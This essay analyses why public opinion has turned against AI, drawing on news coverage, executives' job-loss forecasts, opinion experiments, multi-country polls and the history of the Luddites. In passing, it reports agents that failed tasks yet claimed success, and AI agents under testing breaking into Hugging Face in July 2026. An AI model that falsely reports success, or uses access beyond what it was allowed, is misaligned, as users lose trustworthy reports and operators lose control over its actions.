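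The same problem arises with Blue Rose's finding that people would rather have guaranteed jobs than a basic income if machines did almost all paid work. Money alone can't satisfy that wish, but a cleaner can take pride in her work without believing that only a human could do it. She may want the job because other people rely on her, or because she would be lonely at home.

Computers have been far stronger than the best human chess players for about twenty years, yet millions of people still happily play, most of whom never expected to earn anything from it. But chess players can ban computers from their tournaments, while an amateur illustrator can't keep generated pictures off the websites where she shows her drawings. She may mind AI more than a chess player does, as much because she has no say in this as because AI threatens human uniqueness.

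## Did news coverage and the industry's own warnings turn the public?

A rival to all three claims is that people fear AI because of news coverage and warnings from the companies selling it. This explanation best fits 2023, when concern jumped although few people had used a chatbot. AI executives' best-known forecasts of mass job losses came roughly two years after that jump, so they can't explain it, and there is little evidence that they caused the later turn against AI.

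### From alarm to reassurance

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He accused companies and governments of "sugar-coating" what was coming. That day he had shown on stage how well Anthropic's latest model could write code. In early June, two Anthropic researchers forecast widespread automation of office work within a few years and a "pretty terrible decade" (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic researchers predict a 'pretty terrible decade' for humans*).

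The forecasts became bolder over the following winter. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid workers (cited in Lichtenberg, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months (Fortune, 2026).

In May 2026 the message softened. Sam Altman said that he had been "pretty wrong" about the economic impact and was delighted about it, and Amodei argued that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would expand the remaining 10 percent and produce far more (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). But Anthropic didn't keep to this message. The same week as Altman's interview, its co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that there was a "real possibility"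 of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*). In June, Lichtenberg notes, Amodei said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In July, Anthropic's head of economics wrote that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labour market.

In June, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Wall Street Journal that the industry can't say "hey, all white-collar jobs are gone" and then ask for all the power to build data centres. Suleyman, who works for Nadella, had made one of the boldest such forecasts. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* points out that Nadella was also pitching cheaper models and asking for the public's trust.

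Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thinks that dire predictions are souring young Americans on AI, and he called the booing of AI at that spring's graduation ceremonies a "powerful wake-up call" (Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026)). However, the best-known incident doesn't fit his theory well, because Krugman describes students booing Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as he heralded the coming of AI. They were reacting to enthusiasm about AI rather than a dire prediction.

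### Sales pitch or sincere warning?

Krugman thinks the executives promoted the idea of an AI apocalypse for money. Their claims that the technology would transform the economy dazzled Wall Street and pushed businesses to adopt AI for fear of being left behind. He says they realized only later that the public was listening too. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Portraying AI as dangerous helps companies raise money, because it suggests that only a few can build it safely, but it also frightens customers.

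Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) take this further in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* and call the result a moral panic, sociologists' term for outrage that far exceeds the harm done. Usually, officials and newspapers whip up fear of a marginal group, such as a youth subculture. With AI, they argue, the people raising the alarm are the ones selling the product. In their view, companies that warn their technology could destroy civilisation are also vouching for its power, and protesters who treat "AI" as one autonomous force help the companies by repeating this story. They accept that many of the underlying anxieties are justified. Their argument is about how people talk, and they don't measure how much fear the talk produced.

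The executives say their warnings were sincere. Amodei told Axios that AI makers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest", and asked sceptics to consider what would happen if he was right. Altman said he saw a real risk and thought people should talk about it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that the companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress that outsiders cannot check. Amodei and Olah also published a paper on AI accidents in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, although it was not about jobs.

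The timing of the softer messages doesn't settle the question. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in May 2026, which fits Krugman's theory, since public investors may want reassurance where private ones wanted excitement. But a theory that companies adopt whichever tone helps them raise money can fit almost anything. The theory has more trouble explaining why Amodei returned to gloomy forecasts in June, with the share sale still ahead. He could also have believed everything he said and known that it helped with fundraising.

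An executive's warning can affect people whether or not he means it, but it isn't clear how many people heard the warnings. In February 2026, nine months after Amodei's forecast, 63 percent of voters told Change Research that they had never heard of his company, Anthropic. Some of them may have seen "AI could take half of entry-level jobs" in a headline without noticing who said it. OpenAI was much better known and much less liked, with 15 percent of voters viewing it favourably and 46 percent unfavourably.

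### What the coverage stressed

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed study of the news around ChatGPT's launch. It covers 5,846 articles published from six months before the launch to six months after, on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk.

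The number of articles rose from an average of 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it. The share containing at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Multiplying the two gives the number of articles a month that touched on danger:

- before: 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50
- after: 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377

Readers of these sites could therefore find more than seven times as many such articles, mostly because there was much more coverage of AI of every kind. The true increase may be smaller, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages.

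Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the change came from sentences about particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share about broad or unspecified threats rose from about 15 to 30 percent.

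The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk grew from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, rising especially sharply after 2022, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026).

But reporters don't seem to have singled AI out for negative coverage. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the moral and tone of 8,924 articles about AI, published in four regions between January 2022 and September 2024. American and Canadian stories stood out for morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias. About 33 percent of these AI stories were negative, compared with 41 percent of a sample of stories from the same outlets that weren't mainly about AI. Stories on AI in politics were the most negative, while those on healthcare and finance were generally more positive.

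Other studies look beyond the tone of the news. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines millions of newspaper articles and tweets with 57 interviews of AI professionals and identifies three main debates: how people build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show popular in the tech industry. The guests' conclusions about extinction were more often pessimistic than optimistic (106 to 87), while their conclusions about jobs were more often optimistic (66 to 36).

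If people mostly repeated what they heard, their worries should resemble this coverage. The table compares the coverage with what voters said in their own words when Change Research asked how AI would change things over the next five years.

| Theme | In news and expert discussion | In voters' own words |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Podcast guests mostly optimistic | Most common worry, in about one answer in five |
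| Danger | Fraud, cheating and vague threats in the news, and extinction on the podcast | Misinformation and deepfakes, the second most common theme |
| Company power | Greed and exploitation among the typical morals of North American stories | Wealth gathering among AI's owners, counted together with jobs |
| Human worth | Debate over whether AI is a tool or a mind | Decline of human skills and critical thinking, the third theme |

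Voters' worries about fraud and fakes match the news well. But extinction isn't among their main themes, although nearly as many podcast conclusions were about it as about jobs and relationships combined. Jobs come first for voters, even though the podcast guests were fairly cheerful about them. Voters may have picked up that worry from executives, other news or their own workplaces.

### Does the timing fit?

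The surge in coverage closely matches the timing of the first turn against AI. Nearly all of the rise in Pew's measure of concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, and news about AI's dangers multiplied that winter and spring. In May 2023, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2026) is right about protests when it describes that spring as "mostly a story of astonishment", with no backlash for Hinton's warning to build on, but many people's attitudes were already changing.

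The match between the coverage and the concern doesn't prove that one caused the other, because ChatGPT could have caused both. Still, few adults had used ChatGPT by then, so most must have learned about it from others.

News coverage and public concern match less closely after 2023. Newspapers kept writing more about AI's risks, while Pew's measure of concern stayed flat for three years. Perhaps the people such stories could worry were already worried.

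Amodei's forecast fits the second turn only loosely. Most people expected AI to destroy jobs before he spoke, and the share who did rose by only seven points in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026, despite a year of alarming forecasts. In Napolitan News Service's surveys, opinion of AI was at its best in July 2025, two months after his interview, and worsened only afterwards. The forecasts may have needed time and repetition to affect opinion, but in the same period data centres spread and companies blamed layoffs on AI.

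Another way to test the media's influence would be to compare people who follow the news closely with people who don't. Direct evidence is scarce, and the nearest substitute is how much people say they know about AI. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that 70 percent of Americans told Gallup they were at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up six points from 2024, while the share who think AI does more harm than good also rose. But the people who came to feel more knowledgeable may not be the ones whose opinion of AI worsened. Quinnipiac found that people who know more about AI are both more concerned and more excited about it, but they may have learned about it by using it rather than from the news.

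### What happens when people read a warning

Critics often worry that describing an AI program as though it thinks, decides or understands leads readers to overestimate it, which feeds both hype and fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with an experiment.

The researchers recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, an opt-in panel, between January and May 2026. Everyone answered questions about AI, read a packet of three articles and then answered questions again. The packets came in five versions, assigned at random:

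- Two were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One version used human-like language, saying for instance that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The other spoke of "the mechanisms behind them".
- Two were about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix, again with and without human-like language.
- The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI.

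The first four were neutral, so that only the wording differed within each pair. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right on a reading test, which left 815 people, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers such as doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Participants also described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, so that the researchers could count the human-like phrases in their descriptions.

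The human-like wording made almost no difference. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that outcome.

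Readers of the Doomsday texts became more negative on the question about society, where the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, where the data fitted a change 37 times better. But they didn't change their minds about whether AI would replace workers or how much blame users and developers deserve. The texts were more about catastrophe than employment, so this doesn't show how people would react to a forecast like Amodei's.

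These factors measure how sure we can be that opinions moved, not how far they moved. The evidence on safety testing is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, and the second set may have drawn more doubtful answers regardless of what people read. The question about society was the same both times, but readers may still have guessed what the researchers expected, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that one sitting can't show what years of human-like language might do.

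*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar result from surveys of 89 people before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered it. People who choose to attend such an event aren't typical, but the pattern fits the jump of 2023, when most of the public were new to the subject.

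Warnings seem to sway people more than promises do. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about AI and automation had two and a half times as much effect as an optimistic one on the share of people who wanted politicians to step in.

### Bad experiences

People can notice a chatbot's wrong answers without reading about them in the news. Unlike a belief about who will own the future, this kind of grievance can come entirely from using AI or seeing what other people make with it.

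Users' complaints have grown. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) gathered 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about chatbots and used a language model to classify the tone of those that mentioned only one system. Of these, 38 percent were negative and 20 percent positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025. One of the sharper reactions came when the company forced users to switch to a new model, GPT-5.

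Posts about Anthropic, by contrast, became more favorable. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the negative share fell from 49 to 27 percent and the positive share rose from 20 to 35 percent, with much of the praise going to its programming tool. Amodei made his gloomiest forecasts to date in 2025, but they evidently didn't put off these users, who seem to have judged the company by its product. These users are enthusiasts, though, and many are programmers, so their reaction is weak evidence of how people who only heard the forecasts responded.

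Other Reddit studies describe the problems people have with AI. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found a rapid rise in worries about the privacy and security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Some users described agents that failed at a task and then confidently reported success. Complaints about employers adopting AI too early grew steadily, while posts by people grieving for a discontinued AI companion came in bursts. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) examined complaints on six forums about "AI slop", the popular name for low-quality generated content. Because the researchers chose forums where people discuss slop, their data can't show how many others mind it.

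Harm to minors and scams are harder to classify. A parent whose child was harmed, or a pensioner who lost her savings to a cloned voice, has direct experience, but most people know of such cases only from the news. Teenagers are talking about AI more. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) reports that the share of posts mentioning AI on Reddit's main forum for teenagers rose from 0.43 percent in 2023–2025 to 1.08 percent in the first seven months of 2026, though these posts aren't necessarily complaints.

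A February 2026 Change Research survey allows a rough comparison between voters' experience of AI and their expectations. In the survey, 58 percent of voters said AI had made their lives noticeably different, and 37 percent of that group called the change mostly negative. This equals about 21 percent of all voters, compared with 19 percent who had seen mostly positive change. Seventy percent expected AI to make their lives different in five years. By the same calculation, 30 percent of all voters expected mostly negative change and 18 percent expected mostly positive change.

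People's experience of AI so far has been almost evenly balanced between good and bad, and their pessimism is mainly about the future. About a fifth of voters say AI has changed their lives for the worse, while about half of adults are more concerned than excited. Even if everyone in the first group were also in the second, most of the concerned would have to be worried for some other reason. Some of them have probably seen slop or wrong answers without feeling that their lives had changed, but that doesn't explain why the people who use AI least expect the most harm from it.

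## Why are people in some countries more hopeful about AI?

People in poorer countries are generally more hopeful about AI than people in richer ones, and this difference offers a rough test of the explanations for the backlash. People in Lagos, Seoul and Chicago can use much the same chatbots and hear the same warnings from American executives, but wealth, inequality and trust in government vary widely between the three cities. The test is rough because countries differ in many ways at once, and with only a few dozen to compare, almost any explanation will fit several of them.

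### Jobs and inequality in 37 countries

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 37 countries. Pew interviewed more than 42,000 people between early February and mid-May, according to *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026), a report for the Hungarian news site 444. The American figures match those from Pew's June survey.

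Pew asked people in 37 countries whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a median of 46 percent across these countries expected fewer jobs, 9 percent expected more, 13 percent expected not much difference and 25 percent weren't sure. More people expected losses than gains in 34 of the countries.

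In every country Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, according to АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey. In most countries no more than 10 percent expected the gap to narrow, and the highest figure was 24 percent, in Pakistan.

The table sets these expectations beside Pew's usual question about whether people are more concerned or more excited.

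| Country | Expect fewer jobs % | Expect a wider gap between rich and poor % | More concerned than excited % |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76 | 54 | about 20 |
| Australia | 76 | 52 | 53 |
| United States | 71 | 46 | 52 |
| Canada | 61 | 41 | 50 |

South Koreans are more likely than people in any other country surveyed to expect AI to increase inequality, and as likely as Australians to expect job losses, yet only about a fifth are mainly concerned about AI. Within the United States, people who doubt that everyone will gain from AI are far more pessimistic about it. South Koreans have the same doubts without the hostility, so expecting unequal gains can't be enough to turn people against AI.

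Most South Koreans said they were equally concerned and excited, or gave no answer. They may be weighing expected job losses against an economic stake in AI that Australians lack. For example, Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips that AI data centres need, so a South Korean can expect AI to hurt workers and still think it will make the country richer. This is a guess that Pew's questions don't test.

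People in high-income countries are much more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than people in middle-income ones. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to create jobs (27 percent) than to destroy them (26 percent). In Thailand and the Philippines, more people answered "not sure" than "fewer jobs". TechSpot suggests that people in rich regions fear for white-collar work, which makes up a larger share of their economies.

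Some of the gap exists because countries differ in how many people have an opinion. The 27 and 26 percent in Nigeria leave 47 percent who expected little change or didn't know, so Nigerians as a whole aren't convinced that AI will bring work. Within many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer people are less sure what will happen. But uncertainty can't explain the whole gap. Among people who expected a change, pessimists outnumbered optimists by about 14 to 1 in the United States, by 8 to 1 in Hungary (50 percent to 6) and by 5 to 1 based on the medians.

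### Changes since 2025

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that, across 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. In 2026 a median of 37 percent were more concerned and 41 percent were equally concerned and excited. The three-point rise in concern may not reflect a change in opinion, because the two medians cover different sets of countries. National figures moved little in the countries that Pew surveyed both times. About half of Australians and Brazilians were mainly concerned in 2025, compared with 53 and 52 percent in 2026.

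In 2025 older adults were more concerned about AI than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries. Since then, АПН reports, the growth in concern has come from young people, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Young Americans have also turned against AI, but American politics and disputes over American data centres can't explain the same shift in Poland.

Pew finished its interviews before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Horváth thinks the incident and the warnings that followed made worry about AI more prominent in public debate, so the 2026 figures may already be out of date.

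### Why polls disagree, and the case of Brazil

Five days after Pew's report, Gallup published a survey of 37 countries with nearly the opposite headline. Optimism about AI outweighed concern, although worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of the 37 countries, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

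Gallup and Pew can both be right. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and "excited" is a strong word. Someone who likes a chatbot and finds it useful, but worries about her son's job, could report positive feelings to Gallup and tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited. The two agree much more on how countries rank than on the overall balance of opinion, since both find the most worry in the rich West.

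Brazil's results are harder to reconcile, because surveys rank it differently relative to other countries. In June 2026 GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported a survey by the British research firm Public First, which asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Pew also finds the United States and Canada worried and Nigeria hopeful, and in 2025 only 19 percent of Indians told Pew that they were mainly concerned. But Pew puts Brazil among the most worried countries in both years. Pew's two results for Brazil are about the same, so a sudden change of mood there is unlikely to explain the difference between the surveys.

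Public First's and Pew's results probably differ partly because of how their questions were worded. Public First asked people for a forecast about society, while Pew asked how they feel about AI in daily life. A Brazilian may be nervous about scams and still expect AI to improve the country's schools.

How pollsters reach people may also matter. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face, which brings in people who are rarely online, but it used the telephone in most rich countries. Many international polls are conducted only online. For example, Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries, including Brazil, for Google in autumn 2025. Pew found in 2025 that people with less education were more concerned about AI, and that people who are online almost constantly were more likely to be excited. Online polls reach too few of the first group and too many of the second.

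Suppose 70 percent of a country's adults are easy to reach online and 45 percent of them are mainly concerned, while 68 percent of the other adults are. The national figure is then

0.70 × 45 + 0.30 × 68 ≈ 52 percent,

but an online poll would find 45. If Public First worked online, this could explain a difference of several points. It is unlikely to turn one of the most worried countries into one of the most hopeful without help from the wording. For the level of worry among all Brazilians, Pew's face-to-face samples are the better guide.

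### Faith in science

Polls like these compare national averages. The World Values Survey data that Flanders and Nungsari analysed also show which kinds of people like AI, because each respondent answered questions on subjects such as religion, politics, trust and family. Interviews began in 2024 in 16 of the 24 countries and in 2025 in the other eight.

Of the 40,960 respondents, 19,389 said AI is good for humanity, 14,414 said it is bad and 4,730 had never heard of it. Nearly all the rest didn't know or didn't answer. After weighting, 57 percent of those with an opinion said AI is good for humanity.

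Flanders and Nungsari then trained a model on some respondents' answers and used it to predict what others thought of AI from their answers to nearly 300 questions on other subjects. When comparing a random respondent who called AI good with a random one who called it bad, the model rated the first as more likely to call AI good 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The most useful question was the one on optimism about science, which asked whether science and technology make the world better or worse.

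The science question was the most consistent predictor in the study. The researchers built a separate model for each country ten times, and the question was among the ten best predictors at least once in all 24 countries and at least half of the time in 20. The runner-up passed the halfway mark in only five countries.

General faith in science is therefore an alternative explanation to the three claims. If people judge AI mostly as another product of science, their beliefs about billionaires or human uniqueness might matter little. But three things limit this explanation.

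When the researchers removed the science question, the model's success rate fell only from 77 to 75 percent. Other answers carried much of the same information, so faith in science is partly a sign of being educated, connected and generally confident about change. The question also resembles the one it predicts, because someone inclined to say that science improves the world will readily say that AI is good for humanity. The survey didn't ask who will profit from AI or who should control it, so the study can't directly compare faith in science with the explanations based on gains and power.

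Both economic and political attitudes were weakly linked to views of AI. In a secular, liberal group found partly in Canada and Sweden, people who wanted more redistribution were less favourable to AI, other things being equal. In the richer and more secular countries, people with a stronger sense of personal autonomy and political voice were also slightly less favourable.

### Values and country groups

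Membership in the study's eleven value groups accounts for only 0.7 percent of the variation in individuals' opinions of AI. Guessing that every person has a good opinion of AI would be right about 57 percent of the time. Knowing each person's group would change the guess only for the religious social traditionalists, the one group where critics slightly outnumber supporters. They make up about 9 percent of the sample, so accuracy would improve by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

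The grouping is also unstable. When Flanders and Nungsari repeated it with other settings, or with equal numbers of people from each country, many people landed in different groups. Most findings about what mattered within each group changed too, though the link with faith in science again held.

They sorted countries the same way, using people's values but not their opinions of AI. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco formed a religious and traditional group in which 65.7 percent of people with an opinion called AI good. The figure was 61.0 percent in a secular group of ten mostly rich countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden. It was 57.3 percent in a mixed group of ten, including Nigeria, Colombia and South Africa.

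That ranking leaves out people who had never heard of AI, who were more common in the religious group. Multiplying the published shares gives a rough estimate that includes them.

| Group of countries | AI is good % | AI is bad % | Never heard of AI % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional | 54 | 28 | 18 |
| Mixed | 50 | 37 | 13 |
| Secular | 57 | 37 | 6 |

The religious countries no longer have the most supporters, but they still have the fewest critics. The difference could shrink if more people there hear of AI and dislike what they hear. The figures are approximate because they leave out respondents who answered "don't know", and Morocco recorded no "never heard" answers.

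The religious countries also show that faith in science can't explain why nations differ in their views of AI. Average faith in science is lowest in this group, which includes Egypt, yet people there who have an opinion on AI are the most favourable to it. Within these countries, faith in science had no clear link with liking AI. In secular countries such as Sweden, a person one standard deviation above the national average in faith in science was about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good.

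None of this establishes causes. Flanders and Nungsari describe the analysis as exploratory, and the 24 countries aren't a representative sample of the world. They don't include Brazil, India, South Korea and Australia, which matter most for comparing the polls.

### Are more unequal countries more hostile?

There is little sign that people are more hostile to AI in more unequal countries, as they would be if inequality bred resentment of it. Brazil's income gap is one of the widest in the world and much wider than Australia's or Canada's, but in Pew's survey about half of the people in each of the three countries are mainly concerned about AI. People are most likely to expect AI to widen the gap in countries such as South Korea and Greece, and all but one of these countries are less unequal than the United States.

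The World Values Survey gives the idea slightly more support. The mixed group is the least favourable to AI, and it contains several of the most unequal countries in the sample, including South Africa, Colombia and Guatemala. But among people with opinions, it is only four points less favourable than the secular group, and it also contains Pakistan, where incomes are fairly equal by world standards.

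How hopeful people are about AI may depend more on what they stand to lose than on how unequal their country already is. An accountant in Toronto has a well-paid job and reason to think AI could take it. A street trader in Lagos has no such job to lose, and a free chatbot might help her deal with suppliers. If so, the claim about unequal gains still holds, but people judge AI by their own prospects, which are hard to infer from national income inequality.

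### Countries that own no leading AI company

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, although the strongest public models come from American companies. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that only Italy matched the American level of concern in 2025. In 2026 Australia was level with the United States, and Canada was roughly level. Neither has a company to rival OpenAI, but nor do Nigeria and India, which are among the most hopeful countries. If resentment of gains that go to foreign companies explained these differences, Americans would be among the most content and people elsewhere would resent AI more.

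Many people outside the United States distrust the countries that lead in AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China, compared with 53 percent for the European Union. Axios reports that 48 percent distrusted the United States to regulate AI and 60 percent distrusted China. Foreign control bothers many people, but it doesn't seem to make them dislike AI more than Americans do.

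One reason may be that ownership of AI companies is so concentrated, even within the United States. A nurse in Ohio with no shares gains little from OpenAI's success and may live near one of its data centres, while a nurse in Nairobi can use the same chatbot without living near one.

### Catching up

National income is the best-known predictor of hope. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* describes Ipsos polling for Stanford's 2025 AI Index, in which every country with output per head below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. Richer countries were more cautious, with Singapore as the exception. A separate study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries also found less optimism about AI's economic effects in more developed countries. Its explanations are hard to test:

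- In poorer countries AI can fill gaps in skills and modernise industries, so people see a chance to catch up. In richer ones it competes with people who already have the skills.
- Workers in developed countries know more about information technology, including its dangers.
- Generative AI automates office and service tasks, which are more common in developed countries.

Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies use AI more, have had more training in it and have seen more benefits from it, including at work. They are also more confident that industry will develop AI in the public interest. These differences remain after accounting for age and education. This fits the claim that people turn against AI when they don't share in its gains, since people who think AI is helping them like it more. But the training and benefits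 are self-reported, and enthusiasts may overstate both.

Americans tend to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey. If they are right, the people most hopeful about AI live in the places it will help least, and they could become less hopeful later.

Recent economic growth may encourage the hope of catching up. India, Vietnam and Indonesia have grown quickly for decades, so people there have seen new technology arrive as incomes rose. But Nigeria, the most positive country in Public First's survey, has had little growth in income per head for about a decade, so recent growth can't be necessary for hope.

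### Age and trust in government

Poorer countries have younger populations, and in 2025 young people were less worried about AI in most places, but age can explain only a small part of the difference between countries. In the United Kingdom, Economics Observatory reports, 31 percent of people aged 18 to 34 were mainly concerned, compared with 46 percent of those aged 50 and over. If 30 in every 100 British adults were in the younger group instead of the older one and shared its views, national concern would fall by 4.5 points (0.30 × 15). Even with Greece's unusually wide age gap (18 percent against 59), it would fall by about 12 points. The difference between the United States and India was 31 points.

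Trust in one's own government to regulate AI fits the pattern better. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89 percent of Indians, 74 percent of Indonesians and 72 percent of Israelis trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks. About half of Greeks were mainly concerned about AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. Trust was 81 percent in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia, while the average was 54 percent and the United States was lowest at 31 percent.

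Singapore is both rich and hopeful about AI, which fits the pattern that trust brings hope but not the pattern that wealth brings worry. This supports a version of the power claim in which people accept having little say over AI as long as they think somebody competent is in charge. It would also help explain why being home to the leading AI companies hasn't improved American opinion of AI, since most Americans don't expect their government to regulate those companies well.

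Hope about AI could also lead people to trust their country to regulate it. Pew found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to have this trust, and someone who sees little danger in AI would expect it to be easy to regulate. Surveys that followed the same people through a change of government would help to settle this. The 2025 change of US president is a poor test, because party loyalty could have affected both confidence in regulation and concern about AI.

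## Why did earlier technologies meet resistance or escape it?

People have mostly resisted new technologies that cut their incomes or exposed them to risks without offering them any benefit. They have mostly welcomed technologies that they could choose to use and found useful, even when a few people grew extremely rich from them. AI has met more hostility, and met it earlier, than other digital technologies, but nuclear power and genetically modified food were also poorly received.

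### Spinners, weavers and Luddites

The best-known theory of why technologies meet resistance focuses on income. Frey (2019), in *The Technology Trap*, distinguishes replacing technologies, which take over tasks workers already do, from enabling ones, which make new tasks possible. In a passage Sun quotes on jasmi.news, he contrasts the telescope with the power loom. The telescope showed astronomers the moons of Jupiter and put hardly anyone out of work, while the loom took over the work of hand-loom weavers, who fought it. According to an LSE review of the book, Frey thinks that whether workers then lose their jobs depends on who holds political power.

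The cotton industry is a good test of this theory because machines replaced hand work in both spinning cotton into yarn and weaving yarn into cloth, and workers reacted differently to each change. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Spinners rioted in 1779 but then stopped, because cheap yarn created a boom in weaving. Families could quickly learn to weave and do it at home, and in the good years between 1780 and 1800 a weaver might earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

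When weaving was mechanized, no similar boom absorbed the weavers. Their average pay fell from 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while prices stayed high, so their real wages more than halved. In 1820 there were about 240,000 hand-loom weavers and only 11,000 factory jobs in weaving. This was in the middle of Engels' pause, so a weaver who was 20 in 1806 could be nearly 50 before general wages clearly rose in the 1830s. Some economic historians use a different price index and date that rise earlier, but hardly anyone disputes the collapse in weaving.

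The power loom can't have caused all of this, though. In 1813 Britain had 2,400 power looms and 212,000 hand-loom weavers, and the early machines were barely faster than a person. Weavers' pay was already falling by then. War with France had disrupted trade, and because weaving was easy to take up, the number of weavers had roughly doubled since 1788.

The Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines in night raids between 1811 and 1816, had several grievances. In Yorkshire they attacked machines that finished woollen cloth and replaced skilled men, and in Lancashire they attacked mills with power looms. Frey's theory fits both cases. But in Nottinghamshire, where the raids began, they broke stocking frames, knitting machines that had existed for more than 200 years. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings and hired untrained people at less than the customary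 rates. That complaint was about who set the terms of work, and it could have arisen without any new machine.

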